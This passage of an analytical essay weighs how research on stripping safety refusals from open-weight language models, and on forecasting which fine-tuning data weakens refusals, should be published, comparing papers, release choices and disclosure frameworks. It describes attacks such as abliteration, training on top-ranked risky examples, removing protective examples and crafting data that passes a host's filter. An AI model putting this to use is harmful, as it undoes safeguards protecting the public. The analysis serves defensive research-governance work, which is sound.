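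Some of those models may also be less dangerous than their names suggest. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested publicly available versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On a 100-point safety scale, the one labelled "abliterated" scored only 1.9 points lower than Meta's chat model, while a version fine-tuned with two common training methods scored 14.2 points lower. This comparison is rough, because they gave every model a prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, and all three AI judges agreed on only 22% of the answers.

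The finding has also helped defenders. Han and Takahashi cite several defences based on it, including methods that suppress the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without relying on it. Goodfire used a similar direction to repair the Olmo preference data. It is hard to say whether these uses outweigh the harm, but withholding the finding would have hindered defenders too.

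### Restricting a defensive tool

Han and Takahashi's own tool, the Safety Direction Adapter, uses such a direction to repair fine-tuned models. It extracts the direction once from the original chat model, then uses it to make a small, removable change to the weights of related models, without any training. The tool isn't a forecaster, but the same question applies to publishing it.

They tried it on eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The table shows average scores out of 100, where higher is better.

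| Measure | Original chat model | Related models | Related models with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Resistance to cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |

The adapter more than restored the average safety score, although the models refused harmless requests slightly more often. The size of the benefit is uncertain because using one judge instead of three could turn the average safety gain into a loss. Three of the eight models also got worse overall.

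Han and Takahashi warn that someone could use the same directions in reverse to weaken safeguards, so they treat them as "controlled artifacts". If a conference accepts their paper, they plan to publish the code and reproduction scripts, but they would release the adapters only with a misuse review. They don't say who would do the review or what would lead them to turn down a request.

This restriction probably wouldn't stop anyone with technical skill. The researchers report that extracting the directions for one of the two main versions of the adapter takes a minute or two on a single GPU, and the prompts come from public benchmarks. Anyone with the code planned for release could therefore make a copy almost at once. The other version takes more work, because the original model must first answer many prompts and three AI judges must label the answers. The restriction would mainly affect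 people who want a finished file and can't or won't run the code. It may still help, since many people download ready-made models.

### What the forecasting papers say and release

Five papers on forecasting and tracing the effects of training data can be compared with the adapter. In the table, "None found" means the main text contains nothing of the kind, though an appendix or repository might.

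| Tool (2026) | Misuse discussed? | Code public? | Ranked examples or trained forecaster public? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating Data Features, Wang and colleagues, February | Yes | Paper links to it | None found | None found |
| SAE-based Transferability Score, Zhang and colleagues, March | No; they see no ethical concerns | Paper links to it | None found | None found |
| Risk scores for training examples, Wang and colleagues, May | Yes | Paper links to it | None found | None found |
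| Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution, June | Yes | Paper links to code and data | None found | Harmful answers withheld, sensitive files labelled |
| SimpleLoRIF, Reddy and colleagues, October | None found | None found | Filtered dataset and a tool for customizing it | None found |
| Safety Direction Adapter, Han and Takahashi, November | Yes | Planned after acceptance | Adapters planned | Misuse review for adapters |

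Four of the six groups discuss misuse, but three of those four link to their code, apparently without limiting who can use it.

Chen and colleagues released the code and data for alignment forecasting and printed the fitted formula in their paper, so their trained forecaster is effectively public. Goodfire published its method and also offers it through its commercial platform, where it can turn customers away or close their accounts. That isn't possible once someone has downloaded the code. But Goodfire can only control access to its own version, and anyone with enough skill could build another from the published description.

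### Different tools, different threats

The risk scores are the clearest case, because an attacker could train on the examples with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in their impact statement, where they stress that their goal is defensive and encourage others to develop safeguards, such as fine-tuning methods that take the scores into account. Such methods would help honest developers, but someone who wants to remove a model's refusals wouldn't use them.

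Manipulating Data Features, whose method forecasts the effect of a whole dataset, warns of a different risk, that insights into hidden signals in training data could in theory help someone bypass alignment filters. This matters most for hosted fine-tuning services and public datasets, where somebody might screen the data. The paper recommends using the method for defensive audits and emphasizes "responsible disclosure", but doesn't explain what such disclosure would involve. Its first page links to the code.

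In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) warn of a third threat, that an attacker could use their method to find the training examples that protect a model against a particular kind of request, then remove them. They fitted a simple formula that uses 75 SAE features to predict how strongly Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to refuse a request. They then estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones, would change the formula.

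Habibi and colleagues note that this attack, unlike most jailbreaks, requires full access to the model. That requirement barely limits the risk for open-weight models, because anyone can have full access to them. But the attack adds little to the risk from people who fine-tune their own copy, since they can leave out all the protective examples without working out which matter most. The threat is more serious if an attacker can tamper with another developer's training data, because a few missing examples would be harder to notice than added harmful ones.

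An attacker would need an accurate tool for this, and the method isn't very accurate yet. In the three main tests, the formula was right 64% to 70% of the time when predicting whether the model would refuse. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50% to 68% of the time.

The researchers also tried using the method to improve the training data by removing examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. The table shows how an AI judge rated the resulting models' responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

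| Training data | Correctly refused or answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Examples removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

Automatic removal improved the overall result by only one request out of 200. Human review helped more, but the researchers had no control group with randomly deleted examples and trained each version only once. They describe an attack that would weaken refusal by removing protective examples, but they didn't test it.

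Habibi and colleagues withheld the harmful answers the model wrote during their experiments. This keeps the dangerous text from spreading, but it doesn't make the attribution method harder to misuse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their paper raises no ethical concerns because they used public data and models, with no private information or harmful content. Their reasons don't address what other people might do with the score, but the conclusion still seems reasonable because the score doesn't forecast the direction of a change.

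### A public ranking without a misuse statement

Most of these papers discuss misuse, but SimpleLoRIF is the main exception. Reddy and colleagues released SafeTulu, their filtered version of Tulu 3, and an online tool that lets users choose how much data to remove or filter only certain parts of the dataset. Because Tulu 3 is public, anyone can identify the roughly 188,000 examples missing from SafeTulu.

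The researchers mention running the method in reverse as a possible use, but only to give more weight to data that makes models safer. They don't discuss using it to find data that makes models less safe.

A public ranking of training examples by risk can be more convenient for an attacker than code, because the computation is already done. It can also be useful for models on which it was never tested. Wang and colleagues reused an 8-billion-parameter model's risk scores for a model four times as large. Training the larger model on the riskiest examples gave a harmful-compliance rate of 28.9%, compared with 2.0% for the safest.

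However, the examples removed from Tulu 3 may not be very useful for an attack. Some of them are refusals, so somebody who trained a model on the removed fifth would also teach it to refuse some harmful requests. The researchers tested training without these examples but not training on them alone.

Their results also suggest that the ranking is less informative further down the list. They trained a small Llama model after removing different amounts of data and attacked it with an automated jailbreak:

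| Share of data removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 39.0% |

Removing a second fifth of the data cancelled the benefit of removing the first. The examples in the second fifth may have helped keep the model safe, or the model may just have needed more data.

Releasing SafeTulu has a more definite benefit for defenders. Developers can train on the filtered data without computing the gradients needed to filter it, and it helped a larger model as well as the small ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 7.0% of the time after training on SafeTulu, compared with 11.7% after training on the full dataset and 9.7% after random removal. There therefore seems to be a fairly good case for publishing SafeTulu, but the researchers didn't argue for it by weighing these benefits against possible misuse.

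### Acknowledging a risk without measuring it

Arditi and colleagues at least compared their method with what attackers could already do. The four groups in the table that discuss misuse don't estimate in their statements how much their tools would add to that.

Wang and colleagues had most of the data needed for that comparison for their risk scores. They had ranked the same datasets with several older scoring methods and a reward model. The table shows the harmful-compliance rate after training on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked riskiest.

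| Model and dataset | New risk scores (better of two versions) | Best of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 39.3% | 18.6% |

The new scores did clearly better in two of the six cases, clearly worse in two, and almost the same in the other two. They averaged 58.7%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative.

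This comparison somewhat understates what the new scores offer an attacker, because the best alternative varied from case to case and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The method that reached 84.2% in the first row reached only 1.3% for Llama-2-7B on the same dataset. But the reward model did nearly as well as the new scores on average, so an attacker who always used it would have lost little.

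The researchers could have used these results to argue for publication on the specific grounds that the scores give attackers little beyond existing methods and help defenders more. The impact statement instead says that misuse is theoretically possible and that the researchers have good intentions. Both claims may be true, but they don't help a reader judge how large the risk is.

### What self-written statements leave out

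These statements are a poor measure of how carefully each group thought about misuse. Many machine-learning conferences ask for a section on ethics or wider impact, so whether a paper has one may depend partly on where the group planned to submit it. Reddy and colleagues might have discussed misuse at length before releasing SafeTulu without writing about it, while another group might have rushed its statement to meet a deadline.

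Researchers also have an interest in the outcome, because publishing advances their careers and restrictions make it harder for others to build on their work. When only a tool's builders assess its risks, readers can't tell whether an outsider would have reached the same conclusion, even if the assessment is honest.

Even a careful statement can only cover what its authors foresee. Arditi and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning in 2024, when the best open-weight models were much less capable than they are now. They also assessed a research method, but most people who use abliterated models today have never run it and only need to download the modified model. The same could happen with forecasts if someone uses a published method to rank the examples in a popular dataset and shares the list. The original researchers would have no control over that list, and their statement would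 not cover it.

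## Which publication rules would suit these tools?

A forecasting project can produce a general method, a forecaster trained for one model, and a list of training examples ranked by the damage they do. An attacker needs more skill to use the method than the list, so a single rule for all three would probably be too strict for some or too lax for others. Existing arguments and rules mostly concern other kinds of AI research, and some fit these tools badly.

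### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Forecasts based on activations and gradients rely heavily on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In 2023, AI safety researchers debated online how much interpretability research they should publish. They worried that people who understand models better can also make them more capable, perhaps before anyone learns to make them safe.

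Some researchers wanted to decide case by case, weighing how much a result improves AI safety against how much it improves capabilities. They would publish most work widely but show the riskiest results to a few trusted people first. They thought interpretability had rarely improved capabilities so far, but expected better tools to help with both. They also warned that a few publications would account for most of the effect, so five harmless ones would be weak evidence that a much more powerful sixth was safe.

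Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability researchers should be keeping their work private by the time it reaches insights that would significantly improve AI capabilities. He supported the field and guessed that it was not yet close to such insights, but he expected successful research to reach them before it made AI safe. He thought researchers could still share their work within a network of people from several organizations who had committed not to use it to advance capabilities. He acknowledged that sharing less widely would have real drawbacks for research.

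A reader replied to Soares that people underestimate these drawbacks when they imagine a single big insight solving interpretability, because tools usually improve through thousands of people using them, complaining about them and making small changes. The reader would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years than they would otherwise be, if everyone could by then look inside their own models fairly easily.

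Other critics doubted that interpretability research needed special caution at all. They argued that publishing should help interpretability more than capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities, and that researchers rarely improve a model's performance without trying to.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". They give the example of an attacker who reads how a model recognizes dangerous requests and then words a request to avoid triggering that mechanism. They advise researchers to weigh the potential harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, hold back when the harm warrants it, and help developers fix a weakness before describing it publicly. But they reject dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research itself, because openness lets outsiders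 check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

The 2023 debate was about making models more capable, whereas the main worry about fine-tuning forecasts is that they could help people remove safeguards. The case-by-case comparison still works if we replace "more capable" with "less safe", and the result may be more favourable to publication. In interpretability, people expected the benefits and the risks to grow together. Forecasts can increase one more than the other, as in the DataShield tests, where the better ranking helped defenders much more than attackers.

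Soares's network doesn't carry over well. It depends on members' promises, which could work among a limited number of researchers. The people who might weaken a model by accident include small companies and hobbyists all over the world, and nobody could vet them all. His point about timing carries over better, since a group could publish forecasts while they are weak and stop if they started to work on models hardened against tampering. (Anything already public would stay public, of course.)

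Honest developers presumably far outnumber people who want to strip safeguards, but one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone. The strongest argument for wide use seems to be that it would test the forecasters more thoroughly. Researchers have tried most of them on only a few models and datasets, so letting other people run them on their own data is probably the quickest way to find out where they fail.

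### When publication helps defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a framework for publication decisions in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They ask how much publication would help attackers and defenders beyond what each would have had anyway. Attackers gain little if they would soon discover the result themselves or if they lack the skill to apply it. Defenders gain a lot only if they can use the result to build a countermeasure and get it to the people at risk.

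The risk of publishing a forecast depends heavily on what attackers could do without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people want to strip the refusals from an open-weight model and 95 of them would succeed without a forecast. Publishing one could then add at most 5 successes. If the same forecast kept 200 honest developers from accidentally weakening their own models, publication would be worthwhile unless each extra successful attack did more than 40 times as much harm as one such accident.

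Now suppose the model resists tampering, so that 20 attackers succeed without the forecast and 50 with it. The forecast adds 30 successes, and the threshold falls from 40 to about 7. The same publication could therefore be reasonable today and a mistake once defences improve. (If somebody has already shared a stripped version of the model, extra successes matter less in both cases.)

Shevlane and Dafoe were partly responding to AI researchers who took their ideas about publication from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, repeats the warning and calls the balance between attack and defence unsettled for such systems. No public benchmark measures that balance yet.

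A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately. The vendor writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details after an agreed period, often 90 days. Attackers may then know about the flaw, but they can no longer use it against anyone who has installed the patch.

Developers can't patch weights that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The developer can train a sturdier version, but an attacker can keep the old one. Software users can protect themselves by installing a patch, but the victims of a model stripped of its safeguards have no copy of it to patch, so the attacker controls the update. Licences don't solve this problem either. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which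 the licence prohibited.

The analogy works better for hosted services and public datasets, as the framework's questions show:

| Question | Downloaded weights | Hosted fine-tuning | Public training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers do without the forecast? | Usually | Less easily, because the host may screen data and close accounts | Often, by testing poisoned data on their own models |
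| Can defenders act on it? | Only people who want to keep the safeguards | Yes, the host can change its screening | Yes, the publisher can remove examples |
| Can a fix reach those at risk? | No | Yes, for all later customers | Partly, since old copies remain in use |

The case for publishing a forecast is strong when the model's weights have been downloaded, because attackers gain little from the forecast, even though defenders can't fix anything. Attackers could gain more on a hosted service, but the host can respond, so warning the host before publication is more useful than warning the developer of an open-weight model.

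Shevlane and Dafoe also suggest judging whole strands of research rather than individual papers. This seems right for forecasts, because different groups publish pieces that fit together, even if each paper adds little on its own. One group may describe a scoring method, another may show that scores from a small model also work for a large one, and a third may rank a popular dataset.

### What conferences ask of authors

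The current handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, advises authors to include safeguards for controlled use when they release models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. It also advises authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures if their paper exposes a security vulnerability.

Under the same code, authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. They can do this by describing their source code, so a group could hold back sensitive files and probably still comply.

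It isn't obvious how this advice applies to forecasts. A trained forecaster is technically a model, but Chen and colleagues' forecaster consists of five numbers. The finding that everyday data can weaken refusal resembles a vulnerability, but it affects models from many developers, so there is no single owner to notify.

A ranked list of training examples would count as a dataset. NeurIPS (2026) now requires submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include a machine-readable description of how the authors made the dataset, its limitations and its intended use, partly to reduce misuse. Authors could use this description to warn honest users not to train on the riskiest examples, but it would give an attacker the same information.

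ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing, uses a checklist to ask authors to discuss possible negative effects on society. But authors who discuss a risk don't necessarily do anything about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, only 7 described a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders specific advice.

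The review also found that papers acknowledged dual use more often when they released their code or prompts than when they withheld them (70% against 44%). An acknowledgement is therefore a poor sign of caution. Some groups may withhold code for commercial reasons, or because they haven't tidied it up yet.

### Who has to justify the decision?

Two recent proposals would add a procedure to these statements. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes four levels of disclosure:

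- Everything is public.
- The public version leaves out sensitive details.
- Vetted outsiders get access to the sensitive material.
- The group announces the material now and releases it later, once the risk has fallen or countermeasures exist.

To restrict material, a group would need a committee with at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would describe who could misuse the material and how, estimate the likelihood and size of the harm, consider whether milder measures would work, choose a level of restriction, and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. The committee shouldn't approve the restriction if any of these five parts is missing. A public log would record the decision and the members' names, and others could appeal to a new committee.

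The committee would fill some gaps in the misuse review that Han and Takahashi plan for their safety adapters. But it would meet only when somebody wants to restrict publication, so a group that put a ranked list of damaging examples online without considering restrictions would never have to convene it.

Özcan and colleagues instead place the burden of proof on those who want to publish. They argue that developers should release advanced open-weight models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated. If we applied this standard to forecasting tools, a group would have to show that its tool was safe enough before publishing it, whereas under Navaie's procedure it would have to make a case for holding the tool back. This difference could easily decide whether a tool is published, because there is so little evidence. For instance, nobody has tested the main forecasters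 on hardened models, so it would be hard to show either that they are safe to release for use on those models or that they are dangerous.

The other proposal covers what a paper may claim when its evidence is secret. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) would sort evidence into three tiers. Authors would publish the evidence by default. If publishing it created a material risk, confidential reviewers or approved auditors would examine it and the authors would publish a summary. If that was also impossible, the authors would have to weaken their claim to match what others can check.

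Suppose a group reports that its withheld list of 1,000 examples raises harmful compliance from 10% to 70%. If outside reviewers had checked the result confidentially, readers could give it considerable weight. Without an outside check, the group could mention the result as background but couldn't base its main conclusion on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues intend these rules for claims about highly capable models, so the rules probably wouldn't cover the many forecasting papers that test small models. The principle would still be useful, because it stops a group from getting full credit for a result nobody else can examine.

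### Six ways to publish

The options differ in whom they would stop and in what they would cost everyone else:

| Option | Whom it would stop | Cost to replication and small defenders | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nobody | None | None needed |
| Paper without code | People who can't program the method | High | Write the code from the paper |
| Withholding ranked data | People who want a ready-made list | Moderate | Compute the ranking again |
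| Access through a service | People the provider turns away | Moderate to high | Rebuild the method |
| Staged release | People who would misuse it early | Some delay | Copy the parts already public |
| Warning developers first | People attacking something developers can fix | A short delay | Use old copies of the weights or data |

**Full release** makes errors easiest to find. For instance, the safety test of the activation-averaging method covered only four datasets, and anyone with the code can try the method on more. Small developers also benefit most from full release, since they rarely have staff who can turn a paper into working software.

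**A paper without code** would hinder honest users more than attackers. The formulas are often short (DataShield's score takes little more than some averages and a dot product), and AI agents that write and run machine-learning programs could do much of the reimplementation. An attacker would also need only a rough copy that finds reasonably damaging data. Someone checking a published result needs the same layers, scaling factors and thresholds as the original, and if the replication failed, they wouldn't know whether the fault lay in the method or in their copy.

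Withholding ranked data while publishing the code stops people who only download finished files. For anyone else, the obstacle is roughly the cost of recomputing the ranking, which is about $16 for Tulu 3.

Publishing a filtered dataset, as Reddy and colleagues did with SafeTulu, helps defenders without giving attackers a ranked list of harmful examples. Anyone can work out which examples were removed, but not how they were ranked. An attacker who wanted the worst 1,000 would have to rank them or choose at random, and a random choice would probably do less damage. So it makes sense to publish the filtered data and withhold the scores, provided that a few outside researchers can check them.

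**Access through a service** is a form of structured access, in which the developer keeps the tool and lets others use it through an interface. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this allows the developer to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The same paper proposes that regulators administer access instead of developers, with different tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work.

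*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests stricter conditions for AI systems that do sensitive research. Only trusted academic or government institutions would get access, after identity checks, and auditors could inspect detailed records of their activity. Applying these conditions to a fine-tuning forecast would shut out most of the people who could use it to avoid accidents. The paper also acknowledges the objection that restricted access concentrates power and may slow the discovery of countermeasures.

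A provider could open its service to more people if the service returned less information, such as a single risk estimate for a whole dataset instead of a score for each example. But if the estimate is simply the sum of those scores, a user could work out an example's score by uploading the dataset with and without it. The provider could make this harder by rounding its answers, setting a minimum size for uploads and limiting the number of requests. Each of these measures would also make the tool less useful to an honest developer, who wants to know which examples to delete.

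Customers of such a service have to send their training data to the provider, which a hospital or law firm may be unable to do. Outside researchers can't inspect the tool itself. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that outside evaluators with limited access to a system miss more of its problems. As with Goodfire's platform, the provider controls only its own copy, so a service mainly makes sense for components that are hard to reproduce.

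**Staged release** lets a group learn from each step before taking the next. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described a typical order for an AI system: research papers, then a hosted version, then the weights. That order suits large models because most readers can't build one from a paper alone. But a paper on a forecasting method gives a skilled attacker most of what they need, so delaying the later stages withholds little.

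OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 shows the limits of delaying publication. The company published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, but by August other researchers had trained and released a model about as big as the largest version. The delay gave people a few months to study misuse, but OpenAI didn't control when it ended. A forecaster is much cheaper to copy than GPT-2 was, so any delay would probably be shorter.

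A staged release also needs a result that would make the group stop, because otherwise the stages only delay full release. A group with a forecaster could first give it to a few model developers and measure whether it helps an attacker against a hardened model, compared with choosing data at random. If the forecaster cut the average number of failed attempts from 20 to 2, the group might keep it private.

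Navaie would end a delay once the risk has fallen or countermeasures exist. That condition could be hard to meet for open weights, because old models don't become safer while a tool is withheld, and newer ones tend to be more capable. A fixed review date would at least keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by default.

**Warning developers first** has little downside and is useful whenever the warning leads to a repair. If a group finds that a public preference dataset weakens refusal, the dataset's publisher can correct it before the group announces which examples are responsible. People who have already downloaded the old version would keep it, but later users would get the corrected one. A host could likewise change its filter before the announcement. The developer of an open-weight model can only use the warning to improve its next model, so delaying publication for long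 would help little.

### Three components, several verdicts

None of the people in these debates wrote about publishing fine-tuning forecasts, so the table extrapolates from the reasons they gave.

| Position | General method | Forecaster trained for one model | Ranked list of damaging examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide case by case | Publish | Depends on the model | Show to trusted people first |
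| Soares | Publish until it becomes powerful | Share privately if it becomes powerful | Share privately if it becomes powerful |
| Sceptics of special caution | Publish | Publish | Probably publish |
| Barez and colleagues | Publish | Publish after helping the developer fix weaknesses | Leave out details if the harm warrants it |
| Özcan and colleagues' standard | Wait for evidence of safety | Wait for evidence of safety | Wait for evidence of safety |

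They would disagree least about a general method. Attackers already have cheap ways to remove the safeguards from an ordinary open-weight model, while defenders have few ways to tell which harmless-looking data will do damage. Withholding the code wouldn't keep the method from skilled attackers, so publishing both the paper and the code seems justified for most current methods. The best candidates for an exception are methods that work well against hardened models or that search for data that will pass a host's filter. Soares's reasoning would favour keeping these private, and someone who decides case by case might agree.

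The right rule for a **forecaster trained for one model** depends on how people can access that model and what safeguards it has. If the model's weights are public and it has ordinary safeguards, the forecaster mostly saves people the trouble of collecting completed runs, and honest developers have more use for it than attackers do. If the model is available only through a hosted service, a public forecaster would let attackers test data privately before uploading any. The host could instead run the forecaster and tell customers about problems in their data, which would preserve much of the benefit. Outside researchers would then have to rely on the host's claims about the forecaster's accuracy, unless the host also let a few of them test it.

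The sceptics would object that attackers could train a similar forecaster themselves. That depends on how well forecasts transfer between models. Wang and colleagues' risk scores transferred, but the gradient signal for insecure code transferred in only one direction. A group could measure this before deciding whether to publish. If a forecaster built from public models predicts the hosted model's behaviour nearly as well as the private forecaster does, withholding the private one would protect little.

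People disagree most about whether to publish a ranked list of damaging examples. The list takes the least skill to misuse, and defenders can get most of its benefit from a filtered dataset and a summary of which kinds of data are risky. But anyone who wants to strip an ordinary open-weight model can use openly harmful examples and doesn't need the list. People who care mainly about what attackers can already do would publish it, while people who want evidence of safety first would withhold it. Sharing the scores only with vetted replicators is a reasonable compromise because defenders lose little, but it will mostly stop people who weren't going to put in much effort.

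There is a stronger case for withholding a short list of harmless-looking examples that reliably weaken a particular hosted model. Openly harmful data is a poor substitute for these examples because the host may reject it. The researchers could give the list to the host, so the host can test its filter and its checks on finished models, and publish the examples once they no longer work.
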